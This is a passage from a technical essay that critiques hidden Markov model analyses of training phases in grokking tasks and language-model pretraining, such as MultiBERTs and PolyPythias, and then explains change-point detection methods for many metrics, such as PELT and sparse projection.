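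Leaving out the intercept fixes the signs, but each coefficient then becomes the predicted convergence time of a hypothetical run that spends all its checkpoints in that state. Convergence times are positive, so most coefficients will be positive whether or not the state is related to delay. Of the 17 published coefficients, 14 are positive, including all five for destabilised CIFAR-100. On the poster, four of the six MNIST coefficients were positive, even though the regression did no better than chance. The sign therefore excludes few states, and selection depends mostly on whether some runs skip the state.

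Hu and colleagues don't mention an intercept in their description of the regression, and the instructions for their released software don't cover the regression. They probably didn't use the common default of centring each share on its mean and then picking the smallest coefficients that fit, because those coefficients would add up to zero, whereas theirs add up to 2.95, 3.64 and 5.17.

Differences between coefficients don't have this problem, since a constant added to both cancels out. Each detour state can be compared with the starting state of its map, which every run visits. Of the four detour states, only state 2 in modular addition has a higher coefficient than its starting state, 1.19 against 0.98. The other three have lower coefficients, so moving some of a run's time from the starting state to one of them would make the predicted convergence earlier, not later as the term "detour"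 implies.

### A regression that partly restates its outcome

A run that converges late spends more of its checkpoints in the states before convergence. Suppose three runs, each with 100 checkpoints, begin in a starting state and enter a final state when they converge. One also passes through an optional state on the way.

| Run | Converges at checkpoint | Starting state | Optional state | Final state |
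|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 40 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 60 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

As a fraction of the run, convergence time equals the share of the run spent in the starting state plus the share spent in the optional state. A regression without an intercept therefore fits perfectly, with coefficients of 1 for these two states and 0 for the remaining one. The optional state meets the definition of a detour state because its coefficient is positive and two runs converge without visiting it, even though the slowest run never visited it either.

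The published coefficients for modular addition are close to what we'd expect if convergence time was measured as a fraction of the run and the regression simply added up the time before convergence. States 1, 2 and 5, which runs occupy before they reach a low loss, have coefficients of 0.98, 1.19 and 0.95. The other three states have coefficients of −0.15, −0.20 and 0.18. The other two tasks fit this pattern less well.

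Hu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that they aren't forecasting convergence from earlier checkpoints, and use the regression only to learn a function that links the states to convergence time. The result is sound and useful as a description. Across 40 seeds, the HMM's states track when held-out accuracy rises, although the HMM was fitted only to 14 weight metrics. Accuracy therefore provides an outside check on the boundaries, which agreement among the metrics could not.

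But a description of this kind can't support their other claim, that avoiding detour states speeds up generalisation. They recommend interpreting the coefficients only when the regression is significant, but even a p-value below 0.001 doesn't support this claim. When the outcome is partly built into the predictors, a regression can be highly significant even if no state delays training.

This problem arises only when the outcome is a time. Hu and colleagues suggest using the same regression for other outcomes, such as a measure of gender bias, and van der Wal and colleagues later applied it to the final benchmark accuracy of language models. Neither gender bias nor final accuracy determines how long a run stays in a state.

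### Comparing routes instead of shares

A simpler analysis ignores how long runs stay in each state and compares only their routes. In modular addition, the average convergence times for the three routes out of state 1 range from 1,810 to 5,450 epochs, and Hu and colleagues report margins of between 71.5 and 313 epochs. Route alone accounts for about 98% of the variance in convergence time if these margins are standard deviations, and about 66% if they are standard errors. The association is strong in either case, since the yardstick for three routes, which amount to two free predictors, is 0.051. Most of the association comes from the four slow runs through state 5.

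Even so, the route may depend on the outcome, because the z-scores use each run's mean and standard deviation, which include checkpoints from after convergence. Suppose the weight norm is 60 before convergence and 40 afterwards. If the run converges a fifth of the way through, the mean is 44 and the standard deviation is 8, so the early checkpoints have a z-score of 2. If it converges three-fifths of the way through, the mean is 52 and the standard deviation is 9.8, so the early checkpoints have a z-score of only 0.8.

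The two networks start with identical norms, but after scaling the HMM receives different values for them and may assign them to different states. Late convergence could then produce the fork that seems to precede it. It is unclear how much this affects the published maps. Researchers could find out by scaling all seeds with one common mean and standard deviation, and by fitting the HMM only to checkpoints from before the first run converges. If the slow runs still entered a separate state, that state would be a real early sign of delay.

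### Making forks appear and disappear

The experiments avoid these statistical problems because they change the training. Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network had no layer normalisation, which rescales the values passing through a layer to a standard mean and spread. Hu and colleagues added it and reduced the batch size from 2,048 pairs to 256. The network then converged about 30 times faster, and the timing hardly depended on the seed. The new map was a straight line of three states.

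The size of the speed-up depends on whether it is measured in epochs or training steps. An epoch takes about two steps with the large batches and 15 with the small ones. If the factor of 30 refers to epochs, the unit Hu and colleagues use for the original runs, the speed-up in steps is only about fourfold. The training settings are also slightly uncertain, because the caption of the new map mentions a lower learning rate, while the text and the list of settings give a smaller batch.

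For the opposite experiment, they removed batch normalisation and residual connections, which both make training smoother, from the image network ResNet18. Batch normalisation rescales values using the mean and spread of the current batch. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which gives the training signal a shortcut through the network. They trained this network on CIFAR-100 with 40 seeds and lowered the accuracy threshold from 60% to 40%.

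Some of these runs stagnated for many steps before they improved, and the map now forked on leaving the starting state.

| Transition out of state 3 | Runs | Change in mean singular value | Change in L1 norm | Mean steps to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 2 | 29 | −0.17 | −0.18 | 3,530 ± 460 |
| 3 → 1 | 12 | +0.67 | +0.63 | 7,260 ± 3,010 |

The counts add up to 41 because a run can go to state 1, return to state 3 and then leave for state 2. The slow route takes twice as long on average, but its convergence times vary far more, so some runs that entered state 1 may have lost little time.

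Together, the experiments show that a task's sensitivity to the seed can change with the architecture and training settings, which can make modular addition insensitive and CIFAR-100 sensitive. The map forks when runs differ and forms a line when they don't. This is good evidence that a fork reflects real variation in training, especially since the HMM could also have found a fork in the ordinary CIFAR-100 runs but did not.

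These experiments don't establish that visiting a detour state delays a run. Each one changed at least two features of the training set-up, each of which could affect both the route and the speed. Hu and colleagues suggest a common cause. They conjecture that grokking results from a sharp loss landscape, in which small changes to the weights alter the loss a great deal, and note that normalisation and smaller batches both make the landscape smoother. On that account, a rough landscape produces both the slow runs and the odd weight metrics that the HMM labels as a detour state, so steering a run around the state would not make it faster.

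The states before and after an intervention also aren't the same, because Hu and colleagues fitted a new HMM to each new set of runs, with six states for the original modular addition and three for the stabilised version. The disappearance of state 5 means only that the new model has no optional state. The new runs may still have entered the region of weight space that the old state 5 described.

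Testing whether state 5 itself slows convergence would require changing only whether a run visits it. A researcher could take a checkpoint from just before a run enters the state, continue training from it with several data orders, and compare the copies that enter the state with those that don't. All copies would start with the same weights, so a lucky initialisation couldn't explain both the route and the speed, though the data order could still affect both. A stricter test would change the weight metrics of some copies directly, for instance by scaling down the weights.

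Hu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Liu and colleagues that comes closer to this. Liu's group removed the delay in grokking by keeping the L2 norm of the weights within a fixed limit during training, and induced grokking on new datasets by choosing an unfavourable norm. This is causal evidence about the weight norm, one of the metrics that distinguish the routes in modular addition. However, the limit applied for the whole run, so the evidence doesn't show whether temporarily entering state 5 slows a run.

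## State models of language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the network learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large collection of text. It is harder to study with a state model than modular addition is. A single run takes a lot of compute (Elgaar and Amiri used 2,730 GPU-hours for a model with 410 million weights), so researchers have had to work with three to ten seeds instead of 40. Most runs also use each text only once, so there is no memorised training set and no grokking to serve as a landmark.

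### Five BERT runs that split in two

Hu and colleagues applied their method to five of the MultiBERTs, which are reproductions of Google's BERT trained with different seeds. BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. For each run, the researchers used the 28 checkpoints that the MultiBERTs project had released and computed the same 14 weight metrics as for the small tasks.

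The training map forks at state 2, where two runs continue to state 0 and three to state 3. The loss falls at about the same rate in all five, so the loss curves don't show the split. The paths differ in the mean of all the weights, which ends near 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ in every run but approaches that value from a different direction on each path. It's unclear which direction goes with which path, because the mean initially falls in the two runs that enter state 0 according to the map's caption, but rises according to the accompanying text.

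The five runs do split into two groups, but the difference in mean weight is unlikely to be important, because the mean is hundreds of times smaller than a typical weight. Only the conversion to z-scores puts it on the same scale as the L2 norm. If each run's mean were equally likely to drift up or down by chance, five runs would still split into two groups 15 times out of 16.

Hu and colleagues note that the MultiBERTs differ considerably in gender bias and in how well they adapt to new tasks, and suggest that the two paths may be related to these differences. They didn't test this, and it would be hard to settle with only five runs. Even if the two runs that pass through state 0 were the two most biased, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

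### Ten seeds at each of five sizes

The *PolyPythias* suite is a much better test. It extends Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open language models, and all its runs train on the same 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments). For each of the five model sizes, van der Wal and colleagues fitted a separate HMM to the weight metrics of ten runs, or 1,540 checkpoints. They found that five states was close to the best choice at every size, so they used five for all of them to make the sizes comparable.

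Hu and colleagues converted each metric to z-scores within a run, whereas van der Wal and colleagues describe standardising across seeds. At each checkpoint, they take the ten runs of one size and scale every metric to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The resulting z-score measures how a run compares with the others of its size at that step, not how much its metrics have changed during training. Suppose that at step 50,000 the ten L2 norms average 80 with a standard deviation of 2. A run with a norm of 77 then has a z-score of −1.5. If all ten norms rise by 10 over the next 10,000 steps, its z-score is still −1.5.

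At each of the four smaller sizes, all ten runs pass through the states in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. At 410M, eight of the ten do. The table gives the mean step of each transition, in thousands, and the spread between seeds. The 410M row excludes seeds 3 and 4, which don't follow this order.

| Model size | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
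| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The seeds agree closely at the four smaller sizes. In the 160M models, all ten runs leave state 0 at the same checkpoint, around the end of the learning-rate warm-up. The 410M seeds vary much more. Van der Wal and colleagues at one point attribute this variability to the outlier seeds, but their table excludes those seeds and still shows a spread of more than 20,000 steps for the first three transitions. For the first transition, the spread exceeds the mean, so at least one non-outlier run must have stayed in state 0 until about step 39,000 or later.

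The paper's text also places some transitions much earlier than its table does. It puts the first around step 1,000, the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the last around step 100,000. In the table, however, no second transition comes before step 18,000 and no third before step 58,000. The discussion section fits the table better, placing the second and third transitions between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

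Van der Wal and colleagues also name two phases that are easy to confuse with these dates: an initial learning phase from step 1,000 to 10,000 and a critical learning phase from step 10,000 to 100,000. These phases come mainly from benchmark scores and from tests of the linguistic information in the network's internal representations, and their limits are not HMM boundaries. Later researchers have adopted them. For example, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) use them in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* to interpret their finding that scientific and technical texts do less to move a model towards its final weights early in training than later.

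### Other events around the boundaries

The first transition may be related to the formation of induction heads and several other components. Other researchers have found that these form in Pythia models between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and four of the five model sizes leave state 0 between steps 2,000 and 7,000. Van der Wal and colleagues doubt that this timing reveals much, because the early transitions vary too little between seeds to check whether a run that forms induction heads late also changes state late. They suggest intervening on training instead.

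The later transitions have less support. Most of the linguistic measurements settle by about step 10,000, and van der Wal and colleagues report no abrupt change in behaviour at the second, third or fourth boundary of the ordinary runs. For the 14M models, these boundaries are 34,000 and 36,000 steps apart, and a smooth drift would produce such even spacing.

Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, date changes in training without using latent states. They measured how well the recent movement of the weights predicts their next movement, and compared the result with that for shuffled data. They applied this to the public 70M Pythia run, including its attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different words. One kind of predictability in these matrices had largely faded by step 20,000. Around step 50,000,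 the smoothed loss reached its minimum and the direction of movement in the matrices became more persistent. This persistence peaked near step 75,000, after the loss had begun to rise.

For the 70M models, two of the three dates are 8,000 steps from an HMM boundary. This is weak evidence of agreement, because 45% of the steps that Wang and colleagues examined are within 8,000 steps of one of the four boundaries. If three dates were picked at random, at least two would fall that close to a boundary about 43% of the time. Wang and colleagues also caution that closeness in time is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

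### What a boundary means after scaling across seeds

Scaling across seeds usefully removes from the averages the effect of any cause that moves all the runs equally, such as the learning-rate schedule. Taken literally, though, it makes the shared boundaries hard to interpret. While all ten runs are in the same state, every metric has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across them at each checkpoint. This holds both before and after a boundary that all ten cross together, so the means of the two states can hardly differ.

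The HMM could then separate the states only by the correlations between metrics. For example, runs with a large L2 norm might also have a large spectral norm before step 72,000 but not after it. Such a boundary would mark a change in how sibling runs differ from each other, but not necessarily a new stage of training. If the metrics were instead scaled over all checkpoints and seeds together, the shared trend would remain, and the boundaries could just divide it into pieces.

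The 410M results favour the literal reading. The ten z-scores add up to zero, so if two runs move away from the rest in the same direction, the mean of the other eight must shift the opposite way. If the two groups start with equal averages, that shift can be at most 0.5. At the transition from state 2 to state 3, which only the ordinary 410M runs make, the three leading metrics fall by 0.42, 0.44 and 0.50. So the transition that the two outliers "miss" may partly result from their own departure, which would lower the z-scores of the other eight.

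### Two runs that left the usual path

Van der Wal and colleagues observed loss spikes in only two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M. The map for these runs is also the only one with forks. Both runs enter state 2 early and never reach state 3. The map instead has a transition from state 2 to state 4, in which the variance of the singular values rises by 1.71 standard deviations and the variance of the biases by 1.79. It also has a transition from state 4 back to state 0, in which the same two metrics fall by 2.99 and 2.43 standard deviations.

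The transitions after state 4 coincide with a sharp drop in benchmark accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues compare this with a pattern Godey and colleagues described in 2024, in which the singular values of a small language model first become more uniform and then abruptly degenerate. Because the HMM has only five states, it must assign a damaged network to one of them, so a return to state 0, where every run starts, doesn't mean that the network had become like an untrained one.

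According to van der Wal and colleagues, these runs left the usual path long before their scores fell. If so, the HMM detected trouble before it appeared in the benchmark scores. However, they fitted the HMM to complete runs, and standard decoding uses all the later checkpoints to label each one. A run's early label can therefore depend on its later collapse. Entering state 2 early is also weak evidence by itself, because the ordinary 410M runs enter it at such different times. Skipping state 3 is more distinctive, but nobody could know that a run had skipped it until well after the other runs had reached it.

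Nishida and colleagues provide independent evidence that seed 3 is unusual. They estimated how much each training text moves a run towards its final weights. In all the Pythia and PolyPythias runs they examined except the 410M run with seed 3, literary texts were relatively more influential early in training and scientific and technical texts later. Their method uses no latent states, but it is also applied retrospectively, from the end of the run.

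### Predicting final scores

Van der Wal and colleagues reused the bag-of-states regression to relate the maps to performance. The outcome variable was the run's final accuracy on four benchmarks, standardised across seeds and then averaged.

R² was 0.75 for 14M, 0.64 for 31M, 0.41 for 70M, 0.03 for 160M and 0.99 for 410M. With ten runs and four free predictors, the R² expected by chance is p/(n − 1) = 4/9, or 0.44, so an R² of 0.41 is no evidence of a link. Even 0.75 is consistent with chance, since about one shuffle in eleven would give an R² at least that high. Only the 410M result stands out, as van der Wal and colleagues also conclude.

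That result depends heavily on one run. The paper lists ten numbers for the 410M regression, one per seed, and calls them regression coefficients, but a regression on five states has one coefficient per state. The numbers are almost certainly the scores that the regression assigns to the runs. They add up to zero, as fitted scores would. Their squares add up to 9.62, and dividing this by the total variation in the outcome, about 9.8 (ten runs with a variance of 0.98), gives 0.98, which matches the published R² within rounding. Four other rows of the same table also pass both checks.

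In the 410M row, seed 4 has a fitted score of −2.80, seed 3 has −0.57, and the other eight lie between 0.29 and 0.49. Seed 4 contributes 7.84 of the 9.62 sum of squares, or 82%. A single yes-or-no predictor for seed 4 would reach an R² of about 0.89, and adding one for seed 3 would raise it to about 0.98. The regression therefore confirms that the two runs with unusual maps had unusual scores, but it provides almost no information about whether the map can rank ordinary runs.

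It is also hard to see from these scores how seed 3 met Van der Wal and colleagues' criterion for an outlier, which was an accuracy on a benchmark more than two standard deviations from the mean for the run's model size. If one of ten standardised scores is −2.80, none of the others can be below about −0.76, and the four benchmarks rank the 410M runs almost identically. Seed 3's loss spikes and the result from Nishida and colleagues are better reasons for treating it as abnormal.

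The regression gives little early warning of a bad run. When van der Wal and colleagues repeated it with only the first part of each run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction, so stopping a run then would save at most 16% of its compute. In the far larger *K2-Horizon* runs, a simpler signal, the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights, is informative about a coming loss spike only in the last ten steps before it.

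### Reusing a small model's states

Hu and colleagues suggested reusing a state model across network sizes, because training a very large network with many seeds may be impossible. Van der Wal and colleagues tried this by using the HMM fitted to a smaller size to label the checkpoints of the 410M runs, and fitting a new regression from those labels to the 410M scores. The table compares the results with those of the original 410M model.

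| HMM fitted to | R² | Fitted score, seed 3 | Fitted score, seed 4 | Range for the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.18 | −1.12 | −0.21 | 0.01 to 0.39 |
| 31M | 0.97 | −0.56 | −2.78 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| 70M | 0.97 | −0.60 | −2.75 | 0.19 to 0.67 |
| 160M | 0.96 | −0.58 | −2.74 | 0.25 to 0.69 |
| 410M | 0.99 | −0.57 | −2.80 | 0.29 to 0.49 |

Three of the four smaller HMMs work almost as well as the original. This is a success for the states, because those HMMs were fitted to runs without forks and still gave seed 4 a distinctive mix of labels. The 14M model fails because it doesn't distinguish seed 4 from the other seeds, and its R² of 0.18 is below the average expected by chance.

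Only the states carry over, so "predicting the performance of a larger model" overstates the transfer. The regression still uses the final scores of the ten 410M runs, and the R² measures the fit to those same runs. Seed 4 again supplies about 80% of the fitted variation in each of the three successful cases, so together they show little more than that one very unusual run can be recognised from its states.

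The scaling also defeats Hu and colleagues' purpose, because a z-score across seeds requires sibling runs of the same size, which a developer with a single large run doesn't have. A fairer test would scale the metrics without siblings, fit both the HMM and the regression to small models, and then use each to predict the scores of larger runs held out from the fitting.

### The same texts in four orders

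Elgaar and Amiri compared four text orders, a more deliberate intervention than changing the seed. All four contained the same 2,048-token samples from the Pythia training data. One order was random. The other three sorted the samples from low scores to high by the average age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs. The verb score is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs.

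Elgaar and Amiri trained the 14M models with three seeds per data order, and both the BIC and a similar criterion, the AIC, selected five states for the joint HMM. The runs shared the same sequence of states, but those sorted by word frequency spent longer in the phase labelled P2, and those sorted by age of acquisition or verb variety spent longer in P3. They conclude that changing the order of the data does not create new phases, at least none that a five-state model can detect.

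The joint fit did not guarantee this shared path. If one order had taken the weights to a different region, the HMM could have assigned it a separate state, as it did for some runs in modular addition.

The shared path is still a weak result, because steady drift produces the same pattern. Suppose a metric rises from 0 to 100 in two runs, and each of five states covers a fifth of that range. The first run rises in a straight line and spends 20% of its time in each state. The second follows a square-root curve, rising quickly and then slowing down, so it spends 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36% of its time in the five states. Both runs visit the same states in the same order for different durations, although neither has any phases. Elgaar and Amiri also standardise each metric's trajectory before fitting. If they do this separately for each run, they remove differences in overall level that might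 otherwise have separated the orders.

The map also doesn't show some differences that appear in the study's other measurements. In models of up to 160M parameters, the singular values of the output layer become sharply more unequal late in training with random order, but not with the sorted orders. The final 14M models also differ widely on some grammar tests. On a test of phrases such as "at least" and "at most", accuracy ranges from 26% to 62% depending on the order. The shared path therefore means only that the 14 weight metrics moved through similar regions, and the networks could still have learned different things.

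Elgaar and Amiri do not report separate HMMs for the four orders. Fitting them and comparing the fits with a criterion such as the BIC would directly test whether four sets of states describe the runs better than one. Another check would be to fit the HMM to the random runs alone and measure how well it predicts the metrics of the sorted runs. Testing the differences in duration would also require more seeds. With three runs per order, the six runs from two orders can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even a perfect separation has a two-sided p-value of 0.1.

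### Equal segments as a comparison

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2026) includes a control that these pretraining studies lack, though it uses a different kind of data. Guan trained separate small classifiers on successive periods of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, then used an HMM to divide each timeline into states according to the classifiers' weights. The HMM had 11 states for Reddit and 15 in use for Yelp. The states were useful in one respect, because a classifier did better on data from other periods in its own state than on data from periods in other states.

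Guan then cut each timeline into the same number of nearly equal segments without using the weights. The advantage within a segment was 0.1041 on the Reddit data, compared with 0.1092 for the HMM, and 0.0167 on the Yelp data, compared with 0.0184. The advantage is measured in F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Equal segments thus reproduced 95% and 91% of the HMM's advantage. The remaining difference was statistically significant, and Guan concludes that the HMM mainly refines the locations of a few large shifts.

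Each of these classifiers was trained from scratch, so their sequence is not a single training run. But the same comparison would be easy to run on the PolyPythias, whose checkpoints are public. If dividing training into five equal stretches explained changes in benchmark scores as well as the five HMM states do, the exact boundaries between states would carry little information about what the models learn.

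## Change-point models for many metrics at once

A change-point model estimates the boundaries between phases directly, whereas an HMM places them indirectly, through a few states that all runs share. The change-point model divides one run into segments, each with its own mean, and does not match a segment with others in the same run or in other runs. It is simple enough that we can calculate how much evidence each extra metric adds, and when it adds none.

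### A charge for every boundary

Adding a boundary never worsens the fit, because two means describe a series at least as well as one. A model that only maximised fit would end up giving every checkpoint its own segment. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe the usual remedy, which is to choose the boundaries that minimise

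C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + β × (number of boundaries).

The cost C measures how badly a segment fits. For changes in the mean, it is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean, divided by the noise variance. The penalty β is added for each boundary, so a boundary is kept only if it lowers the total segment cost by more than β, and a larger β gives fewer boundaries. The BIC sets β to ln n for each parameter that a boundary adds, where n is the number of checkpoints.

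Suppose a metric takes the values 0, 1, 0, 4, 5, 4 at six checkpoints, and the penalty β for each boundary is 3. With a single segment, the total squared error around the mean is 25.3. Cutting after the third checkpoint gives two segments with errors of 0.67 each, for a total of 4.3 including the penalty. Another cut would reduce the error by less than 1 but add a penalty of 3, so the model keeps one boundary.

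*Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) separates this problem from the one in which a researcher fixes the number of boundaries beforehand and so needs no penalty. Fixing the number at four would suit a direct comparison with the five-state HMMs in *PolyPythias*, since a run that passes through each of five states once has four boundaries.

### Exact search and pruning

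A run with 154 checkpoints can be segmented in about 10⁴⁶ ways, but dynamic programming finds the best one without trying them all. Let F(s) be the lowest possible cost for the first s checkpoints, and let t be the position of the last boundary before s. Then

F(s) = the minimum over all t < s of F(t) + C(t+1 … s) + β,

with F(0) = −β so that the first segment is free. The best way to divide the checkpoints up to t doesn't depend on what comes later, so the algorithm computes F(t) once and reuses it. For 154 checkpoints, it needs only 11,935 segment costs.

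The algorithm of Killick and colleagues, PELT (pruned exact linear time), also discards positions that can no longer matter. It drops t as a candidate for the last boundary as soon as

F(t) + C(t+1 … s) ≥ F(s).

From then on, a last boundary at s is at least as good as one at t, whatever the later data look like. In the example, F(4) is 3.67, with the last boundary after checkpoint 3. A segment from checkpoint 1 through checkpoint 4 would give −3 + 10.75 = 7.75 on the left-hand side, so PELT permanently drops checkpoint 1 as a starting point. It also drops checkpoints 2 and 3, which leaves two candidates for the next step.

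Pruning doesn't change the answer. It makes the expected computing time proportional to n if the number of changes grows in proportion to the length of the series. Killick and colleagues note that this may not hold when someone samples a fixed period more densely, as when a researcher saves more checkpoints of the same run. In the worst case, the time grows with n². Both are fast enough for 154 checkpoints, and speed matters mainly for repeating the search on thousands of simulated runs to see what chance alone produces.

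PELT's exactness is more valuable here. For given metrics and a given β, it always finds the lowest possible cost, whereas the Baum-Welch algorithm can reach different states depending on its starting guesses. Binary segmentation, an older and usually faster method, doesn't guarantee the lowest cost because it finds the best single cut, then the best cut within each part, and never revises an earlier cut. On hourly wave heights from the North Atlantic, Killick and colleagues found 17 changes in variability with PELT and 6 with binary segmentation, which missed every transition between 2008 and 2012.

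All these methods use the complete training run, so later checkpoints can move an early boundary. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes an alternative that uses only the data so far. At each checkpoint, it calculates a probability for each possible run length, which is the number of checkpoints since the last change. The run length grows by one if there is no change and drops to zero if there is. This kind of method could flag a change during training.

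### Fourteen weak signals added together

The simplest way to segment many metrics jointly is to add up their cost functions. Each metric has its own mean in each segment, but all metrics share the same boundaries. The search algorithm is the same as for a single metric.

Take 14 metrics recorded at 40 checkpoints, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Halfway through, the mean of each metric shifts by half a standard deviation, too little to see clearly in a plot. For a boundary after t of n checkpoints, the z-score of the shift in one metric is

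z = √(t(n − t)/n) × (mean after − mean before).

With 20 checkpoints on each side, the square root is 3.16, so the expected z-score is 0.5 × 3.16 = 1.58. The usual 5% test requires 1.96, which a single metric reaches only 35% of the time.

Splitting a metric at the boundary lowers its cost by exactly z², so the total reduction for all 14 metrics is the sum of their squared z-scores. Each square averages 1 without a change and 1 + 1.58² = 3.5 with the shift, which raises the average sum from 14 to 49. Without a change, the sum exceeds 23.7 5% of the time. A test at the right position with that threshold would detect the shift 99% of the time.

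In practice the position of the shift is unknown, so all 39 possible boundaries among the 40 checkpoints have to be tested, and the largest of 39 sums is more likely than a single sum to exceed the threshold by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% false-positive rate by 39, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.22 for a single z-score and from 23.7 to 35.4 for the sum. With these thresholds, a single metric detects the shift only 5% of the time, while the sum detects it about 85% of the time. The BIC is stricter. Its penalty for 14 new means is 14 × ln 40 = 51.6, which the sum exceeds only about 40% of the time.

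Searching a longer run requires only a slightly higher threshold. With 154 checkpoints and 153 possible boundaries, the threshold for the sum rises from 35.4 to 39.3. Liu, Gao and Samworth (2019), in *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection*, prove that when many series change, the signal needed for detection grows with √(ln ln n), which is almost constant in the number of checkpoints n. Their test compares the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on checkpoints with the same number at the end, rather than examining every position, because one of these comparisons always captures a fixed share of the signal.

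### When the metrics are copies

The gain depends on the 14 metrics varying independently. If they are all copies of one metric, their z-scores are identical and the sum is 14z². Its average is still 14 without a change and 49 with one, but its standard deviation without a change is 19.8 instead of 5.3, and it exceeds 49 by chance 6% of the time. The threshold of 35.4, which should give a false alarm at any one position 0.13% of the time, gives one 11% of the time. Raising the threshold to restore the 0.13% rate reduces the chance of detecting the shift to 5%, the same as with a single metric.

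Real metrics lie between these extremes, and a full covariance matrix can account for their correlated noise. The test replaces the sum of squares with zᵀR⁻¹z, where z is the list of 14 z-scores and R is the matrix of correlations between the metrics' noise. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5 and all the metrics shift in the same direction, the expected value after a change is 18.7 instead of 49, while the expected value without a change is still 14. The 14 metrics therefore carry as much signal as 1.9 independent ones.

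Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For changes that affect all p series, the signal needed to detect a change grows with the square root of p if the series are independent, but with p if every pair has the same fixed correlation. They also find that correlation helps when very few series change. If one metric shifts and the other 13 don't, the 13 provide an estimate of the noise they share with it, and subtracting that estimate makes the shift easier to detect. With a correlation of 0.5, the signal from that metric nearly doubles.

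The covariance matrix has to be estimated from the data. For 14 metrics it has 105 distinct entries, which is too many to estimate well from a segment of 20 checkpoints. It is safer to estimate one matrix for the whole run from the variation within segments. Even an accurate matrix accounts only for noise that the metrics share. If a single cause such as weight decay shifts the means of all 14 metrics and their noise is independent, the sum still averages 49.

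Dependence over time is a bigger problem for training metrics. If neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, the means of the two halves differ more by chance, and the expected sum when there is no change rises from 14 to about 38, above the corrected threshold of 35.4. A test that treats checkpoints as independent would therefore find a boundary in most runs that have none.

### When only a few metrics move

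Adding squares works well for dense changes, which affect most metrics. In a sparse change, only a few metrics move, and the others add only noise to the sum. Another test uses only the largest z-score among the 14 metrics, with a stricter threshold because there are 14 × 39 = 546 chances of a false alarm. The table compares the two tests when the same total signal is spread over different numbers of metrics.

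| Metrics that shift | Size of each shift (standard deviations) | Detected by sum of squares | Detected by largest z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.50 | 85% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 85% | 53% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 1.87 | 85% | 98% |

With so few metrics, the sum of squares is the safer choice unless only one metric is likely to change. The difference grows with the number of series. Liu and colleagues put the boundary between sparse and dense changes near √(p ln ln 8n) affected series, which is about five of the 14 metrics here, though their theorem determines the boundary only up to a constant factor.

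Wang and Samworth (2016), in *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection*, developed a method called inspect for cases where an unknown subset of the series changes. It combines the metrics into one series, giving most weight to those that seem to move:

1. Compute the z-score of every metric at every possible boundary. In the example, this gives a table of 14 rows and 39 columns.
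2. Shrink every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, and set those smaller than that amount to zero.
3. Find the weights, one per metric, that best summarise the remaining table (its leading left singular vector).
4. Add up the metrics with these weights and search the resulting single series for a boundary.

With the ideal weights, the 14 shifts in the example would combine into one z-score of 5.9, far above the threshold of 3.22. But the shrinkage that Wang and Samworth recommend is 1.4, and the expected z-score of each metric is only 1.58, so step 2 would remove most of the evidence. The method is better suited to larger changes in fewer metrics.

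Their simulations show the same trade-off on a larger scale. They generated 500 series of 2,000 time points with one change and varied how many series it affected, keeping its total size fixed. As that number rose from 3 to 500, the typical error in locating the change stayed between 23 and 26 time points for the sum of squares, but rose from 16 to 72 for the largest z-score and from 9 to 24 for inspect. So inspect was the most accurate for sparse changes and no worse than the sum of squares for dense ones.

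In Wang and Samworth's simulations, raising the correlation between neighbouring points from 0.32 to 0.55 increased inspect's typical error from 6 points to 30, although they describe the method as robust to dependence over time. Many training metrics have correlations above 0.55.

A run may contain both kinds of change, for example one that moves every weight metric and a later one that moves a single benchmark score. *High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* (Maeng, Wang and Fryzlewicz, 2026) presents a bottom-up method for detecting both. It starts with every time point as its own segment and repeatedly merges the neighbours that differ least. It ranks all neighbouring pairs twice, by the sum of squared differences and by the largest single difference, and uses the higher of the two ranks, so a pair stays separate as long as either measure is large. The method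 assumes the series are independent of one another, and Maeng and colleagues suggest principal component analysis as a practical way to handle series that aren't.

### A penalty that favours shared boundaries

The group fused lasso of Bleakley and Vert (2011), in *The group fused Lasso for multiple change-point detection*, charges for the size of each jump instead of the number of boundaries. It fits a step-shaped curve to every series and minimises

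½ × (sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of jump sizes),

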